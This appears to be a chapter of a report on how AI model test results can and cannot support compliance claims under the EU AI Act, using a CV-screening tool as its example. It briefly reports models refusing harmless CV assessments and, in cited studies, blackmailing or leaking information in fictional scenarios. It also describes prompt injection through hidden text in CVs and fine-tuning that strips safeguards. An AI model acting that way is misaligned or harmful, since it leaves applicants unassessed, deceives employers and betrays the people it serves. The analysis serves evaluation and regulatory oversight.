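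Two products that use the same model can need entirely different evidence. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) shows this for agents, AI systems that plan and act with little supervision. Most agents share a similar design, so the legal duties depend on the field an agent works in, the actions it takes and the people whose rights it affects.

### Five questions before any reuse

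Anyone who wants to use a model's test result for a high-risk system should ask:

1. Is it the same object and version? The developer tests a model, sometimes in a version that no customer can buy. The firm sells a system that contains the model.
2. Is it the same claim? A result about dangerous knowledge may say nothing about ranking accountants.
3. Are the conditions the same? Prompts, settings, languages and the surrounding software can all change the result.
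4. Does a higher score point the same way? A change that makes a model safer against misuse can make a product worse.
5. Is the proof strong enough for the new claim? A small test may be enough to raise a suspicion but not to rule out a problem.

If the answer is "no", the firm needs its own test before it can make the claim, though the result can still be useful.

### A safety report in the CV tool's file

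Suppose the firm's file cites four results from the developer's safety report.

| Result for the model | Claim about the CV tool | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| The safeguards blocked 99.5% of harmful requests | The tool resists manipulation | The test concerned a different kind of attack |
| Changing a man's name to a woman's made no significant difference in short test questions | The tool does not discriminate | The conditions were different and the test was small |
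| The model answered 97% of general questions correctly | The tool is accurate | General questions are not job applications |
| The model cannot replace a leading virologist | The tool is safe | The result has no bearing on applicants |

A test result may no longer apply when a model's version changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. Its strictest score is the share of groups of four related questions that a model answers correctly on every attempt. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 73.7%. A firm that used Fable 5.2 but cited the older result would be describing a different model. The firm may not notice that the version has changed. Before the researchers ran their tests, Google had retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and was routing requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash.

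A model's settings matter as much as its version. Many models can spend more or less computing time on reasoning before they answer, and developers often report results at the highest setting. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 67.6% on the strict measure at its highest setting and 35.3% at a low one. At the lower setting, Gemini 4 Carbon's score on mathematical and rule-following tasks fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its score on visual tasks fell by only about 3 points. A firm that processes thousands of applications has a financial reason to choose a low setting, and would then need test results at that setting.

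A refusal counts as a success in a misuse test but leaves an applicant without a score in a CV tool, so a better score in one tier can mean a worse product in the other. A virologist's CV may describe growing pathogens, and a model with strong biology safeguards might decline to assess it. Kelly and colleagues counted refusals as failures because all their questions were harmless. Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of its runs, which lowered its strict score from 67.4% to 63.0%. At that rate, 32 of the firm's 2,000 test applications would receive no score. The real rate for CVs could be far lower, but the refusals would probably affect mostly applicants in a few occupations.

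The strength of the evidence is easiest to check in bias tests. Suppose the developer tested the model on 100 suitable men and 100 suitable women, and it passed 80 of the men and 76 of the women. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −7 to 15 points. The developer can accurately report that it found no significant difference. But if the CV firm allows a gap of at most 5 points, this test cannot show that the model meets that limit. Even if the measured gap were zero, the firm would need almost 500 suitable applicants in each group to rule out a gap of more than 5 points.

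### What the developer has to tell the firm

The firm does not have to rely on what the developer chooses to publish. Article 53(1)(b), in Osborne Clarke's edition, requires the developer to give information to companies that intend to build its model into their systems. The information must give them a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations, and enable them to comply with their own duties under the Act. It must also include at least the items in Annex XII:

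- the tasks and types of system the model is meant for, and the acceptable-use policy
- the release date, distribution methods and licence
- the architecture and number of parameters
- how the model works with other hardware and software, including relevant versions and the technical means needed to integrate it
- the format and maximum size of inputs and outputs
- the data used for training, testing and validation, including its type and origin and how the developer curated it

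The file that the developer keeps for the AI Office and national authorities, set out in Annex XI, includes evaluation results and, where applicable, methods for detecting biases in the data. Annex XII does not list either of these.

A firm can still argue that it is entitled to the results, because Annex XII sets only a minimum and the firm can hardly understand a model's limitations if the developer withholds the tests that revealed them. The developer can reply that the legislators included evaluation results in Annex XI but not in Annex XII, and that Article 53(1)(b) protects trade secrets. The developer's case is stronger for complete results and attack methods, but the firm's is stronger for a known weakness that affects its product, because the article expressly mentions limitations. The Commission could settle the matter by using its power to amend Annex XII.

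This duty already applies, except to open-source models below the systemic-risk tier, so a firm that switches to such a model may lose its right to this information.

Article 25(4) gives the firm a second route. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to specify, in a written agreement, the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. The amending regulation, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, added suppliers of an "AI model" to this rule in July 2026. Suppliers of open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not, even if their models have an open-source licence. Like the other high-risk duties, this one does not apply yet.

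The CV firm should use the agreement to ask for:

- the exact version of the model, and notice before the developer changes or retires it
- known weaknesses in reading documents and following scoring instructions
- the results and set-up of any tests with instructions hidden in documents
- the set-up and group sizes of any bias tests, as well as the conclusions
- permission to run its own attack tests, which the developer's usage policy might otherwise prohibit

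A small firm may struggle to get these terms from a large developer. The AI Office may publish voluntary model terms for contracts, but the provision on them still refers only to tools, services, components and processes. In November 2025 the Commission was preparing guidelines on responsibilities along the supply chain, according to a document from the Council of the EU.

A different rule applies when a company turns a finished general-purpose system into a high-risk one. CMS's *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), which Microsoft promoted, gives the example of an employer that uses Copilot Studio to build an agent for scoring and ranking candidates. The employer may become the provider of a high-risk system. Under the amended Article 25(2), the original provider must then supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose "known limitations and failure modes" and give access for testing. This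 is a clearer right to test evidence than anything in Annex XII. But it doesn't apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one, and a sentence in the terms of use could be enough to do that.

### Two meanings of adversarial testing

Both tiers require providers to consider attacks, but the attackers are usually different. In a typical adversarial test of a model under Article 55, the attacker is a user who wants help with something dangerous. Article 15 concerns attacks by third parties. For the CV tool, the user is a recruiter who wants an accurate ranking, and the attacker is an applicant whose CV the tool reads.

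*The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the amending regulation's preamble, lists the risks that the high-risk rules address. The list includes "vulnerabilities to attacks by third parties", but not dangerous requests from users.

| | Test for misuse | Test for manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | A user of the model | An outsider who supplies material that the system reads |
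| Example | Asking for help with a biological weapon | Hiding false qualifications in a CV |
| Successful attack | The model gives useful help | An unsuitable applicant passes |
| Typical defence | Refusals, monitoring and account suspensions | Removing hidden text and limiting what the system may do |
| People harmed | Potential victims of an attack | The employer and honest applicants |

A model can do very well in the first test and badly in the second. Safeguards against misuse screen for dangerous subjects, but "ten years of experience in accounting" is harmless text, and nothing in it should trigger a refusal. Even a hidden command to give a candidate the top score contains nothing about weapons or hacking. The developer's figure of 99.5% is therefore compatible with the firm's finding that hidden text moved about 13% of rejected applicants above the cut-off. The CV-screening study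 *AI Security Beyond Core Domains* reported success rates above 80% for some types of attack.

Article 55 does not limit developers to testing for malicious users. An outsider who takes control of an agent could also cause large-scale harm, so a developer may test whether its model obeys instructions hidden in web pages or emails. This is usually called a prompt-injection test, and it is much closer to what the CV firm needs. It still leaves out false qualifications, the attack that real applicants prefer. The firm also uses its own prompt, text-extraction method and cut-off, each of which can change the success rate.

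The consequences of an attack also depend on the system. The recruitment agents that Nannini and colleagues describe can schedule interviews and draft rejection emails. Hidden text may cause such an agent to schedule an interview with an unsuitable applicant before a recruiter has looked at the ranking. Nannini and colleagues recommend enforcing an agent's permission limits outside the model. For example, the CV firm could prevent the software from sending any message until a recruiter approves it. Testing the model alone cannot show whether this restriction works.

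### Bias that appears in realistic use

Testing a model for bias without the rest of the product can miss differences between groups that appear in use. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, examined hiring decisions by several leading models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet. In simple test prompts, an instruction not to discriminate eliminated differences between groups, as earlier studies had suggested it could. But interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups when the researchers added realistic details, including a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

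The differences consistently favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Someone who looked only for discrimination against Black candidates and women might have missed them. EU law protects men and white applicants too, so the CV firm should test for gaps in both directions.

Karvonen and Marks also reduced the gaps to below 2.5% by neutralising the signals for race and gender inside models whose internals they could access. The CV firm cannot do this because it rents its model, but it can test more realistic prompts. Its customers supply the text that matters most. If each employer adds its own job advert and company description, a test with one advert is weak evidence about the others. The firm could run the CVs from its name-change test with adverts from ten different customers. If the gap stays below 2 points with nine adverts and reaches 11 points with the tenth, an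 average across all ten would hide the problem.

*Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) had already found a gap between standard and realistic tests of gender bias. It compared common measures with three realistic tasks: writing bedtime stories, describing typical users, and writing English exercises. The standard measures had no significant correlation with bias in these tasks, and using them to choose the least biased model for the tasks worked no better than chance. The study shows that a good result on one bias test does not necessarily carry over to another use. It does not show how much bias a current CV tool has, because the models are now out of date and none of the tasks was recruitment.

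Further training can also invalidate the developer's results. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that training GPT-3.5 Turbo on only ten harmful examples removed much of its safety behaviour. Training on ordinary, harmless data also weakened its safeguards, though less. The study measured harmful answers, not bias in hiring, but if the CV firm trained its rented model on past recruitment decisions, it could no longer assume that any behaviour the developer had tested was unchanged. It would have to rerun the relevant tests on the retrained model.

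### Success on one try and success every time

A model that succeeds in half of its independent attempts has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in four tries, but only a 6% chance of succeeding all four times. The first figure may worry a biosecurity expert, because a misuser can keep trying until an answer works. An employer who uses the model to screen CVs should worry about the second, because the tool reads each applicant's CV only once and needs to work that time.

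Kelly and colleagues designed their benchmark to measure this difference. The 544 questions form 136 groups of four, each with an original question and three close variants. The researchers ran every question six times per model. If a model answered a question correctly *c* times out of six, they estimated the chance that four attempts would all succeed as:

C(*c*, 4) / C(6, 4)

Here C(*c*, 4) is the number of ways to choose four of the *c* correct answers, and C(6, 4) is 15. With five correct answers out of six, the single-try score is 83%, but the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the results for the four questions in a group gives the chance that all 16 answers are correct. The strict score is the average of that chance over all groups.

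| Model | Correct on a single try | All 16 answers correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 86% on the strict measure, partly because one wrong answer in 16 fails the whole group. If these models' errors had been independent and equally likely on every question, the strict score would have fallen to about 60%. It stayed higher because errors clustered on particular questions. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model failed every time, and half from questions that it sometimes answered correctly.

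If a CV tool always misreads a certain kind of diploma, it will reject the same people at every employer that uses it, and the error may mainly affect one nationality. If the tool's result changes from run to run, rejection depends on chance. A consistency score that combines the two kinds of failure does not show which one the firm has to fix.

The benchmark's results would fail most of the five questions if the firm used them as evidence for its tool. The researchers kept only test questions that at least one model had failed during the benchmark's development, so the scores do not estimate how often models fail in ordinary use. The models had no system prompt (the standing instructions that a product gives its model) and no tools, and 58% of the test questions included images. The strict score also requires more than any single applicant needs. The firm can use the benchmark's method rather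 than its results.

Suppose the firm runs the tool four times on each of its 400 suitable applicants. The tool passes 288 of them every time, 48 never, and the other 64 in two of the four runs on average. Sensitivity on a single run is still 80%, but only 72% of suitable applicants pass every time, while 88% pass at least once. For the 16% whose results vary, the outcome depends partly on chance. The firm could then send borderline applicants to a recruiter instead of rejecting them, a remedy that the 80% figure alone would not have suggested.

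### Results that do transfer

A weakness the developer has found in a model is usually a better guide to how the model will behave in another use than a test it has passed. If a model obeys hidden instructions in emails, the CV firm should expect it to obey them in CVs until the firm's own test shows otherwise. Evidence that the model resists them in emails is much less informative, because CVs have different formats and applicants use different tricks. The same applies to weaknesses in reading images. The nine highest-ranked models in the benchmark reached 83% to 97% on the strict measure for text questions, but only 64% to 89% for questions with images. These figures do not predict the tool's error rate, but the firm has good reason to test scanned CVs, where the tool's sensitivity fell to 71%.

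Some of the information in Annex XII also helps with planning tests. The firm can use the maximum input size to work out how long a CV the model can process, then test documents just below and above that limit. The origin of the training data may show whether it includes a public collection of CVs that the firm wants to test with. The software versions help the firm find out whether a sudden change in scores comes from its own code or the developer's.

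The developer's evidence can directly support the firm's claims about the model itself. Article 15 covers attacks on pre-trained components, which the firm cannot inspect. Article 55 requires the developer to protect a systemic-risk model and its infrastructure against cyberattacks. Records of that protection, for the exact version the firm uses, are better evidence that nobody has tampered with the model than anything the firm could produce. They do not show that the firm's own servers are secure.

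There is a reasonable argument for having a model's developer run common tests once, such as a standard set of hidden-text attacks on documents, and share the results with everyone. Hundreds of firms may build products on one model. It is wasteful for each to repeat the same tests, and small firms may do them badly. Shared results would also help firms choose a model and find likely problems. They would save firms less than it seems, however, because the expensive part of the CV test is collecting 2,000 applications and paying experts to judge them. The firm would still need those judgements to test its own scoring scheme.

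### When the AI Office supervises both the model and the system

If the model's developer or another company in its group sells the CV tool, the AI Office supervises both the model and the tool. According to the recitals of the Digital Omnibus, this is meant to make supervision more coherent, clear and effective. The exceptions in the amended Article 75 cover critical infrastructure, regulated products and the administration of justice. They also cover systems provided by law enforcement and border authorities, and by financial institutions where financial regulators supervise them.

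The AI Office has the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it supervises. It can demand documents and test data, inspect premises, and order a company to explain its system and provide access to it. Osborne Clarke's edition also includes a periodic penalty of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover for each day a company fails to comply with certain orders.

Because the AI Office supervises both the model and the CV tool, it can compare the evidence for each. If the Model Report describes a weakness to hidden instructions and the company claims in the CV tool's documentation that the tool strongly resists them, the AI Office can ask what the company did to make the tool more resistant than the model. Even with a good Model Report, the company still has to show that its tool works on job applications. The AI Office does not check the tool before sale, because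 the company assesses a recruitment system itself under the internal control procedure. If a system under the AI Office's supervision needs an outside assessment, as some biometric systems do, the Commission must entrust that assessment to notified bodies.

The arrangement does not usually extend to customers, so an employer that buys the tool remains under its national authority unless it belongs to the same group as the provider. A complaint about one rejected applicant could therefore involve both authorities, with the AI Office examining the provider's tests and the national authority examining how the employer used the ranking. If the national authority suspects that the provider broke the rules, it can ask the AI Office to investigate. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 75* requires the AI Office to say within four months whether it will act and, if not, why.

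### How a national authority gets information about the model

The original CV firm rents its model from an unrelated company, so a national authority supervises the tool. Suppose the authority wants to know whether hidden text deceives the tool because of the firm's software or because of the model. It has three places to look:

1. It can demand the firm's documentation and test data, with remote access where appropriate. It can see the source code only if this is necessary and other checks have failed or proved insufficient.
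2. It can ask the developer for the documentation under Annex XI, which includes the evaluation results of a systemic-risk model. Article 53 requires developers to provide this file to national authorities on request.
3. If it still cannot complete its investigation because it lacks information about the model, it can send a reasoned request to the AI Office. The AI Office must supply the information it considers relevant without delay, and within 30 days at the latest.

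A national authority needs the AI Office because only the Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The authority cannot itself penalise a developer that refuses to cooperate. The AI Office also decides which information is relevant, so the authority should describe the suspected fault precisely. Asking for tests of how a named version of the model handles instructions hidden in documents is more likely to produce something useful than asking for "all safety evaluations", which could produce hundreds of pages about pathogens. If the developer never ran such a test, the authority will have to test the tool itself or order the firm to do so.

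A general-purpose system can itself be the product, such as a chatbot that recruiters can use directly to rank CVs. The national authority must cooperate with the AI Office if it has sufficient reason to think that such a system breaks the rules.

The national authority has to keep what it learns confidential, so it may know more about the model than the firm it is investigating. The authority could find that the developer knew about a weakness and never told the firm. The firm would still be responsible for a tool that fails, but the developer may have breached its own duty to inform companies about the model's limitations. A firm that asked for this information in writing and kept the answers can more easily show what it could have known. Article 89 also allows companies that build on a model to complain to the AI Office about the developer.

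## Using bias, accuracy and robustness scores for claims about systemic risk

The developer of a general-purpose model usually publishes accuracy, bias and robustness scores with each release, and firms that build on the model run their own tests. Good results on these tests are not enough to support a claim in the developer's Model Report that the model poses no systemic risk, even though the Code of Practice names both bias and unreliability as possible sources of such risk. Higher accuracy can make a model more dangerous, so a test that underestimates accuracy can understate the model's systemic risk, although the same error would be cautious when assessing a CV-screening tool built on the model.

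### Bias and reliability in the Code

Appendix 1 of the Code, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, contains several lists, and a provider has different duties for each.

| List | Relevant entries | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Examples of risks | Risks to non-discrimination | Draw on the examples in its open search for risks |
| Possible sources of risk | "Discriminatory bias", "lack of performance reliability", a tendency to "hallucinate" | Consider them when identifying risks |
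| Specified risks | None of these | Assess all four risks in every case |

The Code defines a source of systemic risk as a factor that might give rise to such a risk, alone or with other factors. A poor bias score therefore shows that a source is present. To establish a systemic risk, the provider would also have to find that the risk meets the Act's definition, including the requirement that the harm can spread at scale.

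Suppose 300 hiring tools use the same model and together process 6 million applications a year. If 20% of the applicants are suitable and a quarter of those belong to group B, the tools assess 300,000 suitable applicants from group B each year. If the tools' sensitivity were 5 percentage points lower for group B than for other applicants, they would wrongly reject an additional 15,000 people a year. A bias test can estimate only the 5-point gap, and only if the test resembles real hiring. The developer needs other evidence to show how many tools use the model, whether they all disadvantage the same group, and how often recruiters correct them.

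The CV firm's 16-point gap is weak evidence about the model, because the firm's scoring scheme may have caused it. If ten unrelated firms found a similar gap against the same group, the model would be the likely cause. Collecting such results from customers would be a sensible part of the developer's monitoring after release.

### The dispute over the list

The independent experts drafting the Code presented their third draft on 11 March 2025, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* reports that this draft moved discrimination from the compulsory list of risks to the optional one, leaving four risks that every provider had to assess. The final Code has the same four compulsory risks.

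The drafters base their argument on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. When the final Code appeared, its chairs called this requirement the core of the definition. Bias fits the requirement poorly because small and outdated models discriminate too. The drafters also wanted the duties to be proportionate. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) adds that a provider remains responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks for which the Code contains no specific measure.

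Critics thought this reading too narrow. The Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), a digital-rights group, pointed out that Recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias and discrimination. CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) objects that the draft requires a causal link between high-impact capabilities and the risk. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of CDT Europe told Euronews (2025) that providers would be free to ignore the most serious risks to fundamental rights. Tech Policy Press also cites a public letter in which the Act's lead negotiators opposed the drafters' position.

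A joint letter from civil-society groups, published by CDT (2025), argues that in practice outside evaluators would examine only the risks that the provider had identified. It adds that providers could argue that they need not tell companies building on their models about optional risks they had not selected. The letter also says the Code would be a poor template for a future standard because it would not indicate where an investigation of fundamental rights should start.

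The drafters have the better argument about the wording, because Article 3 itself requires the link to high-impact capabilities, and a recital can help interpret an article but not override it. But the definition also mentions a model's reach. Hundreds of firms may choose a model for hiring because it is so capable, and the same bias would then affect all their hiring tools. Such a risk is arguably specific to the most advanced models.

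The groups were right about outside evaluation, because the final Code still ties it to the risks a provider identifies. Their point about information for other companies is weaker, because the Act requires providers to explain their models' limitations regardless of which risks they identify under the Code.

The Code's final wording is slightly stricter than the draft, which listed the other risks "for potential consideration". Providers now "will draw upon" the Code's examples when they search for risks. A provider can still conclude that discrimination by its model is not a systemic risk, but it must record the key decisions in its assessment. The AI Office can ask for that record, and a provider that had published poor bias scores would need a good explanation for its conclusion.

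### When a better model loses its exemption

Suppose the developer releases a new version of its model, and the CV tool's accuracy rises from 88% to 93%. If sensitivity has also improved in both groups, the firm has a stronger case that its tool meets the Act's requirements.

The developer may have a harder case to make, because it keeps its exemption from outside evaluation only if the new version scores no higher than the reference model on capability benchmarks, apart from a minor increase that does not materially raise the risk. Accuracy on CVs is not a capability benchmark, and it may have risen only because the new version reads scanned documents better. But suppose the model's general capability score has also risen, from 71% to 76%.

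The Code does not specify how many points count as minor. If 5 points is too many, the developer loses the exemption for that risk and must look for outside evaluators. It may also have to publish a summary of its Model Report, which the Code never requires for a model that is similarly safe or safer. An improvement can therefore create more work for the developer. This is appropriate because a more capable model may also be better at planning an attack.

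Sample size also affects whether the results can support the exemption. If the general benchmark has 500 questions, and the errors of the two versions are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 5-point increase runs from about −0.5 to 10.5 points. The exemption requires the new model to be no more capable. Although the interval includes zero, it also includes a gain of 10 points, so the test cannot establish this. With 2,000 questions, the interval would run from about 2 to 8 points, which excludes zero. The Code requires a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error, so a developer should not benefit from using a small test.

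Greater reliability can also either lower or raise systemic risk. The Code lists a lack of reliability as a source of risk, and an unreliable model could cause accidents in a power grid or a hospital. But a reliable model is also more useful to someone who misuses it. If an attack has ten steps and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it completes the whole sequence in 35% of attempts, assuming independent errors and no corrections. At 98% per step, it succeeds in 82%. A rise in a robustness score from 90% to 98% would benefit nearly every customer, but it would also more than double the chance of completing the attack.

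Bias scores matter less for the exemption because the benchmark condition covers capabilities, and bias is a propensity. They are relevant to a separate condition, that the provider knows of no difference in propensities that could materially increase the risk. If a provider has identified large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, a new version with a wider gap between groups could fail that condition even if it is no more capable.

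### When a weak test is cautious

Suppose a model answers 88% of a set of questions correctly with a simple prompt and 93% with a better one. A firm that tests its product with the simple prompt and declares 88% accuracy understates what the product could achieve. The firm may lose sales, and some applicants may suffer from errors it could have avoided, but nobody relies on accuracy that the product lacks. If the questions concerned dangerous biology and the developer's risk level began at 90%, a developer that used only the simple prompt would wrongly place the model below that level.

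In the high-risk tier, weak tests are only sometimes cautious, depending on whether the tester is looking for something good or something bad.

| Test | What a weak test does | Effect on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on CVs | Understates accuracy | Cautious |
| Bias between groups | Misses a gap | Makes the tool look fairer than it is |
| Hidden text in CVs | Misses attacks that work | Makes the tool look more secure than it is |
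| Dangerous capability | Understates what the model can do | Makes the model look safer than it is |

The CV firm's attack test used techniques that applicants are likely to try, but a criminal group would have more time and skill. A developer that uses the test for a claim about systemic risk would therefore introduce another possible underestimate of the risk.

The effect also reverses when a test overstates performance. *Bench-2-CoP*, a 2025 study of benchmarks and the Code, notes that OpenAI included data from two mathematics benchmarks in GPT-4's training. A score inflated in this way would seriously weaken the evidence of accuracy for a CV tool. In a test of knowledge about weapons, it would make the model look more dangerous than it is, which is at least an error on the side of caution.

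Comparisons with a reference model need particular care because an error in either score can produce the exemption. If the developer spent months improving its prompts for the old model and then used them unchanged on the new one, the new model might score lower than it should. Leaked questions could inflate the old model's score, which would also make the new model look less capable by comparison. The developer should put equal effort into both models and use questions that neither has seen.

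### COMPL-AI's scores for twelve models

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues tried to cover the Act with a single set of benchmarks in *COMPL-AI Framework* (2024). They translated the Act's requirements into technical ones and matched existing benchmarks to them. They pooled the duties for high-risk systems, general-purpose models and systemic-risk models, then labelled each requirement with the categories it applies to. They tested 12 models on up to 23 benchmarks, converted every result to a score from 0 to 1 and took simple averages.

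| Principle | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3-70B | Llama 2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | 0.83 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Privacy and data governance | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Transparency | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.58 |
| Societal and environmental well-being | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Overall | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

GPT-4 Turbo had the highest overall score of the 12 models, and Llama 2-7B shared the lowest. The models are now long out of date, but how their scores combine is still instructive. Every model scored at least 0.96 for privacy and for well-being, so two-fifths of the overall score hardly distinguished the models. Guldimann and colleagues explain that the privacy test could not detect memorised personal data in any model, and treat the near-perfect results as a weakness of the benchmarks. Without those two principles,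 GPT-4 Turbo would average 0.74 and Llama 2-7B 0.54.

GPT-4 Turbo's average fairness score of 0.68 hides a similar difference. The model scored 0.86 on tests of biased answers but only 0.50 on tests of discriminatory decisions, such as whether its estimate of a person's income depended on their sex. The second result is much closer to what the CV firm needs to know.

COMPL-AI also lets one result support claims about both tiers, because it assigns the same robustness tests to the rules for high-risk systems in Article 15 and to the adversarial testing of systemic-risk models in Article 55. Some of these tests add spelling mistakes or dialect to general-knowledge questions. Others try to hijack the model's instructions, which is closer to an attack, but none of the tests measures whether a model could help someone build a weapon. This mapping was more understandable in 2024, before the Code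 existed, than it would be now. The researchers found no usable benchmark for corrigibility, a term they took from the Act's wording on how easily people can correct or reverse an AI system's outcomes.

Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they tested models in isolation and used only a few benchmarks for each requirement. They could not convert scores into findings of compliance because no standard set a sufficient score. They also state that COMPL-AI is not official auditing software. A provider can use it to find weaknesses, but an overall score of 0.84 does not mean that a model is 84% compliant.

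### How much of the Code common benchmarks cover

Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, examined whether widely used benchmarks test the capabilities and propensities in the Code. They reviewed public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google, and chose five benchmarks that those companies used, plus a newer one, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Together the six contained 194,955 questions. They then used a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to classify every question by which of these capabilities and propensities it tested.

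On average, benchmarks devoted 61.6% of their relevant questions to hallucination, 31.2% to reliability and 17.2% to bias. These shares total more than 100% because one question can count in several categories. Only 31 questions concerned offensive cyber capabilities, and 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear capabilities. No question tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or automate AI research.

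Prandi and colleagues then grouped the categories under the four specified risks. The Code provides no such grouping, so they had to judge which capabilities and propensities could contribute to each risk.

| Specified risk | Questions counted | Share of all questions | Questions on the most direct capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful manipulation | 171,846 | 88.2% | 642 on manipulating, persuading or deceiving |
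| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 3,396 | 1.7% | 17 |
| Cyber offence | 1,595 | 0.8% | 31 |
| Loss of control | 844 | 0.4% | 0 on evading oversight |

The figure of 88.2% for manipulation is a poor guide to the specified risk, although the paper concludes from it that companies are well equipped to measure risks related to misinformation and stereotyping. Almost all of the questions behind that figure are included because they test hallucination or bias. Many of the hallucination questions come from a general-knowledge exam in which any wrong answer counts as a hallucination, but getting a date wrong is not an attempt to manipulate anyone. Only 0.3% of all the questions directly concern manipulation, persuasion or deception. The other three totals have the same weakness. For loss of control, for example, 813 of the 844 questions concern misalignment, and most of those test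 knowledge of ethical theories.

The classification seems good enough for the main conclusion. Prandi and colleagues had experts label 597 questions and compared their labels with the language model's. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa (where 1 is perfect), was 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities. A sample of that size would probably contain no cyber or weapons questions, so it is weak evidence of how well the model recognised them. But even if the model had missed nine out of ten, the six benchmarks would contain only about 480 such questions, or 0.25% of the total.

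The choice of benchmarks is a more serious limitation. The researchers' survey shows that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported using a benchmark from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. The six benchmarks in the study include neither this one nor the tests that companies run privately or commission from outside evaluators. The study therefore shows that the most common public benchmarks cover the specified risks badly, but it does not show that developers fail to test for those risks. The study also lists 13 capabilities and 9 propensities, whereas the final Code lists 14 and 10. One missing capability is causing persistent and serious infringements of fundamental rights, and including it might have made some of the bias questions more relevant.

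### Safety scores that track capability

A benchmark may have "safety" in its name and still mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested a wide range of benchmarks for this. The paper first gave each model a capability score, using principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of results on 12 ordinary benchmarks that best accounted for the differences between models. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation. The paper then calculated how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means they are reversed.

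| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | The model avoids common misconceptions | 81% |
| ANLI | It solves reasoning questions chosen to fool older models | 82% |
| BBQ, clear questions | It answers correctly when the text settles the matter | 77% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | It avoids stereotypes when the text does not | −37% |
| Discrim-Eval | It treats groups alike in decisions such as loan approvals | 33% |
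| Three kinds of jailbreak | It resists attempts to bypass its safeguards | −28% to −43% |
| WMDP | It lacks knowledge useful for weapons or cyberattacks | −81% to −88% |

For comparison, ordinary capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers called anything below 40% low. They concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks closely track capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as progress on safety, which a company could do by training a larger model and reporting its higher scores on those benchmarks.

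The first and last rows matter most for systemic risk. As models became more capable, they tended to repeat fewer misconceptions and to contain more knowledge that could help an attacker. A rising TruthfulQA score is therefore often a sign of higher systemic risk, even if a developer cites it as evidence of lower risk. Scores on most bias tests hardly correlate with capability, so a good result on Discrim-Eval is almost no evidence about whether a model could help with a cyberattack.

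The choice of metric can determine whether a score tracks capability. The two halves of BBQ use similar questions about the same social groups, but only the half with clear questions tracks capability. Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting that half as a safety result, although the benchmark's creators had included it as a comparison. Ren and colleagues also found this contrast in tests of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Of two common measures, the Brier score had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while the root-mean-square calibration error had a correlation of only 20.1%.

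The paper's criticism applies less to the high-risk tier. If a diagnostic system misses fewer cancers because its model is more capable, patients are safer, and Article 15 requires accuracy whatever its cause. A high correlation between a benchmark score and general capability is a problem only when someone uses the score to support a claim about a separate property. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good.

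In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined newer models and benchmarks for agents. They ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025, and measured capability with two tests of academic knowledge. Capability correlated at +0.60 with success at customer-service tasks, on a scale from −1 to +1, but its correlation with safety varied. More capable models were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information in fictional scenarios (−0.44), while their resistance to jailbreaks was almost unrelated to capability (+0.08). When the researchers added newer models, for a total of about 40, these two safety correlations changed to −0.16 and +0.34. The intervals for both changes included zero, so the shift may be due to chance. A developer therefore cannot apply a fixed correction for capability to its safety scores.

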